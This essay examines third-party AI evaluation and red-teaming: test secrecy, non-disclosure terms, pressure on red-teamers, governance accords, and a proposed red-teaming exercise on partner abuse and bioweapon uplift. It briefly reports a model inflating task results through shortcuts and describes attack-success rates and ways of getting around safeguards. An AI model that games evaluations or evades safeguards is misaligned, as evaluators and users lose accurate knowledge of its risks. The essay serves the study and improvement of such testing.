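Even a test that isn't dangerous can lose its value. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) warns that a model may score well because the questions were in its training data or because it found the answers online during the test. The playbook recommends private or newly written questions where possible.

Publishing prompts can also weaken tests for everyday harms. DisaBench used 175 prompts for each model. If all of them became public, a developer could correct its model's answers to those 175 and leave its behaviour on similar questions unchanged. Blind users who asked one of those exact questions would benefit, but the next test would make the model look much safer than it was.

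Keeping test questions secret makes reflexivity harder because critics cannot look for a tester's hidden assumptions in questions they cannot read. Critics also need to know how the answers were scored. OpenAI gives the example of METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The estimate was about 13 hours at first, but fell to about six without the successes that reviewers found the model had earned through shortcuts. A reader who saw only one figure would not know how much the estimate depended on whether those successes counted.

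Evaluators can manage this conflict by publishing a sample of the test questions, letting a few critics read the rest in private, and releasing the whole set when they replace it. Continually writing new questions is expensive, but examination boards do it every year.

### Confidentiality agreements

Outside assessors who work with OpenAI before a release sign non-disclosure agreements. The company has published excerpts from its contracts, which is more than most companies do. Under one excerpt, the tester must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval, and the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date are confidential. Under another, the tester's own work and the terms of the agreement are also confidential.

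A developer has fair reasons to want secrecy before a launch. Competitors would like to know what a new model can do, and an early version may have faults that the final one lacks. Ahmad and colleagues point out that testers with early access could also gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business. If the secrecy ends at launch, it reduces accountability only slightly, though people who might have objected to the release learn of any problems too late to stop it.

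These reasons are weaker after launch. One of OpenAI's contract excerpts lets researchers publish non-commercial work on the publicly available model without the company's approval, which is reasonable. But a developer may never release the early version that a tester studied, so its outputs could stay confidential for years under terms like these. Under the same terms, SecureBio would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish what it found in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra.

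OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. Neither purpose requires a general power to approve publications. The developer could have a right to remove hazardous details, with an outside referee to settle disputes, and a right to publish a reply to anything it thinks is mistaken. A power to block accurate and harmless criticism serves only the developer's convenience, even if the developer never uses it.

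### Release dates and life inside the company

Affected people need time to learn what a model does, compare their experiences and decide what worries them. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. That may be enough for specialists with a prepared set of prompts, but it is hardly enough for a group that first has to find members.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, examined how such pressures affect red-teaming. They interviewed 17 people in China who did the work or were closely involved in it, including employees of technology companies, contractors and university researchers. By their count, red-teaming often began after the software was finished (11 cases) and occasionally just before its release (4 cases). Any serious finding at that stage meant expensive changes, and managers did not always welcome it.

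One contractor's team attacked a weather-prediction system and produced false disaster reports, which managers at first thought might make good publicity. The team then found that it could switch off the sensors that supplied the AI with data, a basic design flaw that the defenders could not fix. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. Another contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win.

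Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance and describe two other patterns. Inertia occurs when red-teamers work so closely with developers that they attack where the developers expect. "Mediocracy" is their word for doing only what regulators demand. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant firm in the industry, since regulators were then unlikely to single it out.

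Red-teamers also tended to have little authority. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. At one company, managers gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography to women after men complained about how it affected them, partly because the managers thought women were less likely to leave. A company may therefore give marginalised people a large role in red-teaming because they find it harder to refuse, rather than because it values their knowledge.

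The study shows that these things happen but not how often. Participants were 26 years old on average, more than half had less than a year's experience, and some recruited others they knew. Only two were women. Conditions may be quite different at the largest American developers, which have more money and more experienced testers.

Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, which would also reduce the conflict over release dates. People can choose harms, agree on definitions and write prompts months before a model is finished, then run the test in a few days. A developer would still have to delay the release if the results were bad, and a competitor might get ahead. A rule that applied to every developer would distribute this burden more fairly than relying on one company to delay voluntarily.

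### Who pays the testers

OpenAI says that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct pressure to report favorable results, but assessors can still hope for another contract. The Chinese contractors' stories suggest that a manager can say very little and still make clear what is expected.

Developers have to help fund testing, because few others have enough money, but they do not have to choose the tester. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to develop a test. A government can do it alone, work with contractors or give grants to outsiders, or companies can do it themselves. The paper recommends sorting tests by criteria that include conflicts of interest and the information and skills each test needs. A company may be the only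 body able to test for a fault deep inside its training process, but many outsiders could compare how a model treats two dialects. For tests of the second kind, letting the developer choose and pay the tester is convenient but not necessary.

### Legal risk and "woke AI"

Suppose a developer tests its model on job applications and finds that the model marks down speakers of African-American English. If the company doesn't fix the problem, a rejected applicant's lawyer may later use the test to show that the company knew about it. The company's own lawyers may therefore prefer that nobody run the test. Ahmad and colleagues mention legal considerations as one reason to use internal red-teamers when external testing would be impractical, though they give no examples.

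The company's one fair complaint is that a developer who looks hard for faults can appear worse than one who never looks. But the applicant has lost the job whether or not anyone measured the bias. Legislators could deal with the complaint by requiring every developer to test and reducing penalties for those that find a fault and repair it promptly. They should not stop injured people from using the results in court, since this would protect the developer by weakening the claims of the people it had harmed.

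The US government has added a commercial reason to avoid the subject. Its 2025 AI policy plan, *Winning the Race*, recommends that federal agencies buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also recommends removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from a federal guide to managing AI risks. An executive order issued the same month, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, made ideological neutrality a condition of federal purchases.

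Supporters of this policy have a point. A model that changes the race of historical figures to make a picture more diverse gives a wrong answer, and an agency shouldn't pay for a model that favours a political party. The policy doesn't forbid tests for discrimination, and a developer that wants to prove its model neutral has to measure some kinds of bias. But one customer may see a test of how a model treats Black applicants as ordinary quality control, while another sees it as evidence of "woke" priorities, so a cautious sales department might prefer to publish results on political balance and say little about race.

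There is little evidence that this has happened. One of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees mentioned the political climate, but developers' scores for bias had fallen before the plan came out in July 2025 and rose in the quarter it was published. Developers may have changed course as early as January, when the administration took office, but their scores had begun to fall well before then.

### When almost everyone is affected

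A general-purpose chatbot has so many users that no single community can claim to be the one affected. Ren and colleagues asked red-teamers whom they were protecting. One named people who easily believe what they are told, another named teenagers, and a third named only her company's customers. A developer could reasonably ask which of these groups it should answer to.

A developer can recruit a different group for each harm instead of finding a single community for the whole model, because each harm affects a narrower group. Women and girls whose photographs are online have the most at stake in a test for sexualised images, and blind people in a test of cooking advice. If a developer chose 30 harms, recruited ten people for each and paid each person $300 a day for two days, the fees would come to $180,000. Recruitment and support would add to this, but the total would still be small for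 a company that trains frontier models.

Some harms are too widely spread for this approach. If a chatbot slightly shifted the political opinions of everyone who used it, few of them would know it, and an organisation that claimed to speak for them all would be hard to believe. An elected government has a better claim to represent the public, although it would have an obvious interest in which way the opinions moved.

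### Partial solutions

Representatives with security clearance could see findings that a developer cannot publish. OpenAI's governance framework notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so for some risks clearance may be the only way to let an outsider check. A cleared representative could confirm that a developer's public summary was honest. But she could not tell her community what she had seen, so it would have to trust her instead of the developer. The vetting could also exclude many of the people concerned, such as recent immigrants or people with criminal records.

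Tiered disclosure gives the public a summary, approved testers more detail and a regulator the full results. Delayed disclosure suits weaknesses that a developer can repair. Researchers often publish flaws in ordinary software this way, after the manufacturer has had time to fix them. But instructions for making a pathogen would be just as dangerous after a delay. Both methods fail if the developer alone decides what is too dangerous to release, because it can classify an embarrassing result as hazardous. An outside referee and a fixed date for reviewing each withheld result would make this harder.

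Independent boards could act as referees, but the existing ones are not very independent. At OpenAI, a committee of the company's own board oversees management's decisions about safeguards. A Bloomberg news item, *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), reported that the company also planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced security practitioners. OpenAI consults a network of doctors and a council on well-being too. These groups may give excellent advice, but their members are experts and their role is advisory. To hold a developer to account, a board would need members whom the developer could not dismiss and some power to make the developer respond.

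Legal protection would help people who test a model without the developer's invitation. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Harley Geiger, of the Hacking Policy Council, pointed out that existing laws protect people who look for security flaws, but said they needed to explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination and other harmful outputs. Without that protection, someone who opened several accounts to compare a chatbot's answers to different dialects might lose the accounts or be sued.

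Many speakers wanted a "safe harbor", a guarantee that testers who follow certain rules will not be punished. After the incidents of 2026, the rules should presumably require testers to keep their tests away from other people's systems. A safe harbor would let outsiders look for harms that a developer would rather not document. But it would not give them access to an unreleased model or oblige the developer to reply.

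Medical trials offer a precedent for giving affected people a regular role. American AIDS researchers began to set up community advisory boards around 1990, after activists demanded a say in how trials treated patients. Members typically comment on a study's aims, consent forms and recruitment plans. Many trials also have a separate data monitoring committee, whose independent members see confidential results during the trial and can recommend stopping it. Similarly, AI developers could have a community board discuss which harms to test for and how testers are treated, since these topics need little secrecy, and have a small cleared group examine the dangerous results.

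The precedent also has weaknesses. Advisory boards usually cannot stop a trial, and researchers can consult one without changing anything. In 2004 the Cambodian government halted a planned trial of an HIV-prevention drug under political pressure from sex workers, who protested, among other things, about the lack of long-term insurance against side effects. A trial has a definite location and a list of participants, and researchers generally need an ethics board's approval to begin. A community board for an AI model would have none of these advantages unless a law or contract provided them.

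### Whom developers answer to in December 2026

The main rules and commitments on outside testing make developers answer to governments or to auditors the developers hire, and give affected people little or no direct role.

The White House Accord is a voluntary agreement that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is "morally binding", so for now nobody can sue a company for breaking it, but Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that it leaves room for later legislation.

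The companies have since accepted deadlines, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31 each must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 each must have minimum standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor could usefully find serious faults in a company's controls, but it would be reporting to its own client. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this part of the accord a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. The question is a good one, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who may do them.

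The US government also has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. It has not published the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the framework covers the models' hacking abilities. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read it but that developers of open-source models had largely been left out. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. Officials then declined to produce the most important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

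Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret. The executive order behind the framework, the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for classified benchmarks, and a published list of hacking tasks would help both attackers and developers who wanted to inflate their models' scores. Information about who decides whether a model passes, or what happens if it fails, seems much less useful to an attacker. Without this information, the public cannot hold even the government to account for the testing.

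The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight, because developers use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's governance framework publicly summarizes how the company follows the code. OpenAI writes a report on each covered model's risks and considers at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. An Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance, which gives European regulators a company within their jurisdiction. Under the framework, outside testing remains largely at OpenAI's discretion, since the company "may" seek input from independent evaluators and "other stakeholders". A regulator can demand explanations that a member of the public cannot, but it may not ask about the harms that worry a particular community. The Chinese red-teamers who worked through official lists of several thousand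 sensitive words also answered to a government, but that did not make them any clearer about which users they were protecting.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, promises outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The text does not specify who decides when testing is appropriate, so a developer could sign it and keep making that decision alone.

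## A red-teaming exercise designed by the four guidelines

Suppose a developer is preparing a new version of a general chatbot. Some of its users live with a violent or controlling partner and want to know whether that partner is tracking their phone. Some of these partners also use the chatbot and want to know how to track a phone. The chatbot can't reliably tell the two apart, because a controlling partner can claim to be the victim.

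Victims have few other places to ask for help. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) say they know of only three clinics in the United States that specialise in abuse through technology. The National Domestic Violence Hotline already recommends a chatbot called Ruth.

### The conventional plan

The developer's red team might start from the company's usage policy, which forbids help with stalking, harassment and violence. It hires ten people who are good at attacking models and gives each of them 40 hours. Each prompt takes eight minutes, so they write 3,000, such as a request for help hiding tracking software on a wife's phone, or the same request disguised as a scene from a thriller. At $50 an hour, their work costs $20,000. Another model checks each answer against the policy and finds that 60 break it,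 so the team reports an attack success rate of 2%.

Experienced red-teamers might want more than this plan offers. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) conclude from their work at Microsoft, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, that the human element is crucial and that social harms are pervasive but hard to measure. But the plan resembles the single-message testing that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found in their interviews.

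The plan would find some dangerous answers, which the developer should fix. But the attack rate counts only answers that break the policy, and bad advice to a victim usually doesn't. Prakash and colleagues put questions about partner abuse to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots built for victims, Ruth and Aimee. Many of the questions came from survivors, meaning people who have experienced such abuse, whether or not it has ended. Experts judged 86% of 268 answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. In 21 cases a chatbot suggested a VPN against spyware, a hijacked account or online harassment. A VPN hides a user's internet address but does nothing about spyware already on the phone. In 80 cases a chatbot failed to warn that a partner who loses access may become more abusive.

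The 86% figure sounds worse than it is, because an answer could fall short by leaving out one useful step. The models are also long out of date, and apparently no one has published a retest on newer ones. Even so, an attack rate would have missed nearly all of these faults. It would also give a perfect score to a chatbot that was useless to victims because it refused every question about tracking.

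### Choosing harms and recruiting testers

The redesigned exercise adds eight steps to the conventional plan. The costs below are invented to show rough proportions, and assume that everyone, including survivors, earns $50 an hour.

| Added step | Main guideline | Extra hours | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose harms with survivors and support workers | Relevance | 160 | $8,000 |
| Recruit and protect testers | Accountability | 80 | $4,000 |
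| Write conversations that unfold over time | Experience | 200 | $10,000 |
| Score answers with experts and survivors | Experience | 200 | $10,000 |
| Discuss disagreements | Reflexivity | 60 | $3,000 |
| Let people outside the company stop the exercise | Accountability | 40 | $2,000 |
| Report back | Accountability | 60 | $3,000 |
| Check whether the developer acted | Accountability | 200 | $10,000 |
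| Total | | 1,000 | $50,000 |

Twelve survivors and eight support workers meet for two four-hour workshops to choose which harms to test for. They might list harms that a usage policy would probably not mention, such as advice that alerts a partner, a chat history that the partner can read, and answers too long for someone who has five minutes alone. Another might be the chatbot helping a controlling partner write messages that sound caring but cut the victim off from friends.

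Singapore's red-teaming challenge offers a way to rank such a list. In late 2024 the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts in language, culture and society from nine Asian countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the experts gave examples of prejudice in their countries and voted on the most worrying kinds. The organisers had supplied nine categories, but Indian participants added caste and South Koreans added physical appearance.

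The vote also had a weakness, because voting favours common concerns over those of small groups. No country's experts put disability or sexual orientation among their top three concerns, although Koreans had described prejudice against people who use wheelchairs and Indonesians had described prejudice against LGBT people. The partner-violence workshops could therefore reserve a third of the places on the final list for harms that only one or two people raised. For example, a migrant whose partner controls her visa might need a test that no other participant would vote for.

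The workshops should take place while the developer can still change the product. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They found that such events let the public test only systems that companies had already built. Survivors who object to how a chatbot stores conversations need to say so before engineers have built the rest of the product around that design.

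Recruiting survivors through shelters would be easiest, but shelters serve only some of them, as Wylie's clinic committee found in Ontario. Men would be especially hard to reach this way, since *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) notes that services underrepresent male survivors. Prakash and colleagues instead asked 1,133 people on a survey site about bad experiences with technology, without mentioning partner abuse. From the answers they identified 141 survivors, of whom 114 completed the main survey properly. A developer could recruit both ways and compare the problems each group raises.

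Screening, counselling and paid rest would protect testers from some of the distress that the Korean red-teaming study measured. Unlike most red-teamers, survivors also risk a partner discovering what they are doing. The organisers should lend them devices, let them choose how to receive messages, and pay them under a name that reveals nothing on a shared bank statement. Recruiting only people who have left the relationship would be safer. Support workers could then describe the situation of people still in one, though less well than those people could.

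### Conversations that unfold over time

The redesigned exercise adds 200 long conversations, half from the victim's side and half from the controlling partner's. Survivors and support workers outline the stories. Google's STAR study suggests that outsiders can do the typing, so professional testers do it, which spares survivors from playing their abusers. People who run programmes for violent men could advise on the controlling partner's half.

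In one scenario, a woman asks whether it is normal for a husband to read her messages. A week later she asks about opening a bank account, and the week after that about renting a flat. The chatbot might answer each question sensibly, but if it remembers earlier conversations, it might also show a reminder about the flat to whoever next opens the app, including her husband. In another scenario, a man asks how to share locations within a family, then how to persuade his wife to leave the feature on, and finally whether her recorded movements match what she told him. A worried husband could send any one of these messages, but together they show that this man is monitoring his wife.

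The best-known public exercise supports the case for testing ordinary conversation. In August 2023, 2,244 people tested eight models at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The developers included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Participants held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics in two and a half days, or about eight per person. According to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful attacks were hard to distinguish from normal use. Users who innocently described their preferences could lead a model to tell them what they wanted to hear. A victim who has come to believe that her partner's jealousy is her own fault might lead a chatbot to agree with her in the same way.

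These were 2023 models, and people at a hacker convention are not typical users. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes how the 2024 successor event moved away from one-off prompts towards a more realistic evaluation process.

Single prompts are still attractive because they are easy to score and reuse. Singapore's organisers gave three points for eliciting bias with one prompt and only one point for doing it with three, because they wanted material for an automated benchmark. Of the successes, 86.1% took a single prompt. This shows that bias was easy to elicit, but because the scoring favoured single prompts, it is weak evidence about harms that take longer to appear.

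UNESCO's guide *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Chowdhury, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) makes the work easier still by supplying fill-in-the-blank prompts. It grew out of an exercise on violence against women and girls in which senior diplomats and UNESCO staff were the testers. In one of the guide's two worked examples, a user asks for insults about a woman journalist in several languages. In the other, a teacher asks the model to assess two maths students with identical records. In the model's output, David could "excel further", but Chineme could grow if she had the chance to build her confidence. Neither example concerns partner violence.

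Anyone can follow this method, which is an advantage. But the comparison is weak evidence of gender bias, because it uses only one answer for each student, and the names suggest different ethnic backgrounds as well as different genders. A model may also answer the same question differently the next time. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that an application protected its secret data in one attempt and revealed it in another, although the prompt was identical. The partner-violence team should therefore run each important conversation several times and change one detail at a time.

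### Scoring and disagreement

A specialist in phone and account security, a support worker and a survivor each read every conversation. They judge whether the advice would work, whether following it could put someone in danger, and whether a frightened person could follow it. For the controlling partner's conversations, they judge how much the chatbot helped him. The team reports results for the victim's and the partner's conversations separately, so the developer can't improve its overall score by refusing everyone.

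Prakash and colleagues' results show why neither experts nor survivors should do all the scoring. Experts judged 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, a higher share than for any other chatbot, yet survivors were most confident in following Aimee's advice. This suggests that advice can feel trustworthy and still be dangerous. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because survivors rated their confidence rather than the safety of the advice and did not see exactly the same answers as the experts.

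Experts had mostly found that answers left things out, but survivors' comments described answers as overwhelming 71 times, and one of Ruth's answers ran to 692 words. A developer that relied only on the experts would probably make the answers longer. If it also listened to survivors, it might have the chatbot first ask whether the user is safe and then give one step at a time. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* describes a protocol of this kind, which turns standard questions about partner violence and other risks into a script for a chatbot.

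In its ARIA pilot, the US standards institute NIST (2025) combined expert judgements with testers' impressions. Developers should also publish the two separately, so that dangers aren't lost in an average.

In Singapore, annotators accepted only about 60% of the answers that participants had flagged as biased. The annotators had to mark each answer harmful or not harmful, and some would have preferred a scale. One participant objected when a model suggested cities in Bihar to a man from Bihar who was looking for a wife. IMDA thought the objection might be unwarranted, since many Indians look for a partner from their own region. The reasons on each side would have been much more useful than a vote on this answer.

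The partner-violence team would select the 40 conversations that raters disagree about most, and six people would discuss each one for 15 minutes. Suppose a chatbot tells a victim to call the police. A support worker approves, but a survivor without legal residence points out that the call could lead to the victim's deportation. Both have a point, and the chatbot needs to find out more before giving this advice. Where people still disagree, the report should give both views and identify who held them by role, not name.

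### Stopping, reporting and checking

Any tester can end a session without losing pay, and a counsellor can end one if a tester is in distress. Two survivors and an independent support worker, acting together, can stop the whole exercise. They might do so if a chatbot with access to email began contacting real people, or if a tester's former partner learned of the project. The developer can stop the exercise for safety or security, but must give the committee its reason in writing, so it can't quietly end a test that is going badly.

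This committee can't prevent the model's release, so it has less power than some participants in Dennler and colleagues' workshop wanted. For a general chatbot that millions of people use for other things, a better compromise might be to let the committee delay one feature, such as memory, until the developer has answered a serious objection.

The public report should leave out details that survivors use to protect themselves, such as where one might have hidden a second phone, what excuse let her leave the house, or how she collected evidence without her husband noticing. A controlling partner could read the report and look for the same signs. Prakash and colleagues found apparent questions from abusers on the forums where survivors ask for help, so this risk is plausible. The organisers can report that the chatbot gave away a hiding place without naming it. The developer may need more detail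 to repair the fault, but survivors should decide which details to share and be able to withdraw them. The organisers should also withhold any prompt that made the chatbot give working help with surveillance, at least until the developer has fixed the fault.

Within 30 days, the organisers send testers a plain account of the findings, and the developer lists what it will change, what it won't and why. Survivors read a draft first, because they may notice that it reveals too much or misunderstands them.

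Participants can't even assume that a report will be published. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days testing AI systems at an exercise in Virginia that NIST ran with Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways to get around safeguards. NIST never published the results, reportedly for political reasons (The Decoder, *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*). A participant confirms in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025) that the team's report was never published. A contract could prevent this by giving the organisers the right to publish everything except the dangerous details after a fixed date.

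The last step is to test the chatbot again, with 100 new conversations on the same harms so that the developer can't pass by correcting only the old answers. This takes about 200 hours, including scoring. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest following up after six months or a year, but developers now release new versions every few months, so it would be better to test the first repaired version and then each major release.

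No published account appears to trace a change in any model to the exercises at DEF CON, in Singapore or at UNESCO. Outsiders could not have checked the DEF CON or UNESCO models for improvements, because the DEF CON organisers released conversations without identifying the vendor and UNESCO kept its model anonymous. Singapore's organisers planned to turn their data into benchmarks, but the 2026 challenge tested something different, whether simulated applications leaked secret data. The developers may have made changes privately, and the participants' work may have taught the public something, but there is no evidence that it made any particular chatbot safer.

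### A fair comparison

The redesigned exercise costs more than the conventional plan, so it ought to find more. An independent research group could test whether the four guidelines explain any improvement by running both plans on the same budget.

The group would hire twelve teams of professional testers and assign them at random to three plans. Each team would get $40,000, or 800 hours, to test the same version of the chatbot. This budget would cover the first seven steps of the redesign, since the researchers would do the checking themselves. Four teams would follow the conventional plan and could write about 6,000 prompts each. Four would follow the redesigned plan with survivors and support workers. The other four would also write long conversations for both victims and controlling partners, but would rely on published research instead of consulting survivors or support workers. These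 last four teams are needed to tell whether any advantage came from the survivors or just from the longer conversations. Testing would cost $480,000, plus the cost of judging.

The researchers would publish every team's instructions, because wording alone can affect the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had an automated attacker follow 45 versions of red-teaming instructions. Its attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). The instructions with examples also differed in other ways, so the examples may not have caused the whole gap. Human testers may also react differently. Still, a team that receives vivid examples from survivors might do better just because it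 has examples, so the third group should get equally detailed ones from published sources.

The main outcome would be the number of distinct, serious faults each team found. A fault would count if someone outside the team could reproduce it in at least three of ten fresh attempts and most judges agreed that it could seriously endanger a person. Dangerous advice to victims and useful help for abusers would count equally, which would give the conventional teams a fair chance. The researchers would also measure testers' distress and how many faults the developer fixed within 90 days.

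Judges should not know which team found a fault. Long conversations would give this away, so an editor would rewrite every report in the same short format and reproduce the fault in a fresh conversation. The judges would then guess which plan each report came from, to test how well the blinding had worked. Half of the judges would be survivors or support workers and half would be security specialists, and none would come from the teams. If the two halves favoured different plans, the researchers would publish both results. The researchers could also check the facts in technical advice, such as whether a recommended app finds a tracker.

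Four teams per plan is few, but it is enough to detect a large difference. If two plans were equally good, the chance that all four teams on one particular plan would beat all four on the other would be 1 in 70, or about 1.4%, because there are 70 ways to choose four teams out of eight.

The researchers should say in advance what would count against the guidelines. If the redesigned teams found no more serious faults than the conventional ones, the guidelines would have failed here as a way of finding faults. If the redesigned teams beat the conventional ones but not the third group, the improvement would be due to longer conversations and better preparation, and the case for involving survivors to find more faults would be much weaker.

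This second result is quite possible. Prakash and colleagues noticed the missing warnings about retaliation themselves, though none of them had experienced partner violence. Two had training in supporting victims. Survivors in their survey raised the same fear 72 times, but the experts had already listed it. A developer would still owe survivors an explanation of how it handles the risk to them.

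### The same redesign for a weapons test

Suppose the developer also wants to know how much the chatbot would help a novice make a biological weapon. Testers call this help "uplift". Some of the eight steps apply well to this question, but others hardly apply at all.

Almost anyone could be a victim of such a weapon, so no group corresponds to the survivors. Outsiders could still help choose which harms to test for. Farmers might ask whether anyone tests whether a model would help someone spread crop or livestock diseases, and nurses might point out which kinds of outbreak would overwhelm a hospital first. But outsiders could not judge which attacks are technically feasible, so specialists would have to make the final list.

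Recruitment changes almost completely. The organisers need virologists to judge the work and novices to attempt it, and they must check that neither group is likely to misuse what it learns.

Tests that run over an extended period fit the guidelines best, because making a weapon is a long project and a novice would come back to the model with new questions after each failure. Anthropic's 16-hour research problems for Mythos 5.2 were already far more realistic than a single prompt. The test also needs a comparison group that works without the model, because uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

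The wording of the attacker's instructions also affects the results. When Feffer and colleagues told their attacker to seek "physical harm" in general, it succeeded against one well-guarded model 13.9% of the time. When the instructions emphasised step-by-step directions for making ricin, a poison, the rate fell to 5.3%. The model probably recognised and refused the more specific requests, but the broad instructions also let the attacker look for harms that were easier to elicit. Neither figure measures uplift, because a model can comply and still give directions that don't work.

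Virologists would therefore do the scoring. A novice's confidence would be unreliable for the same reason that survivors' confidence in Aimee was. The same rules for disagreement would apply, since a lone virologist may be right.

Someone outside the company should still be able to stop the exercise, but here it would be a biosafety officer instead of a committee of survivors. In the partner-violence exercise, the organisers withhold a few details and publish the rest. Here they would publish only the method, the general conclusion and the reasons for any decision to release the model, and would show the full results only to people with clearance.

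The developer's repairs need checking as much as they do in the partner-violence case. Outsiders with the right access can check them, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra.
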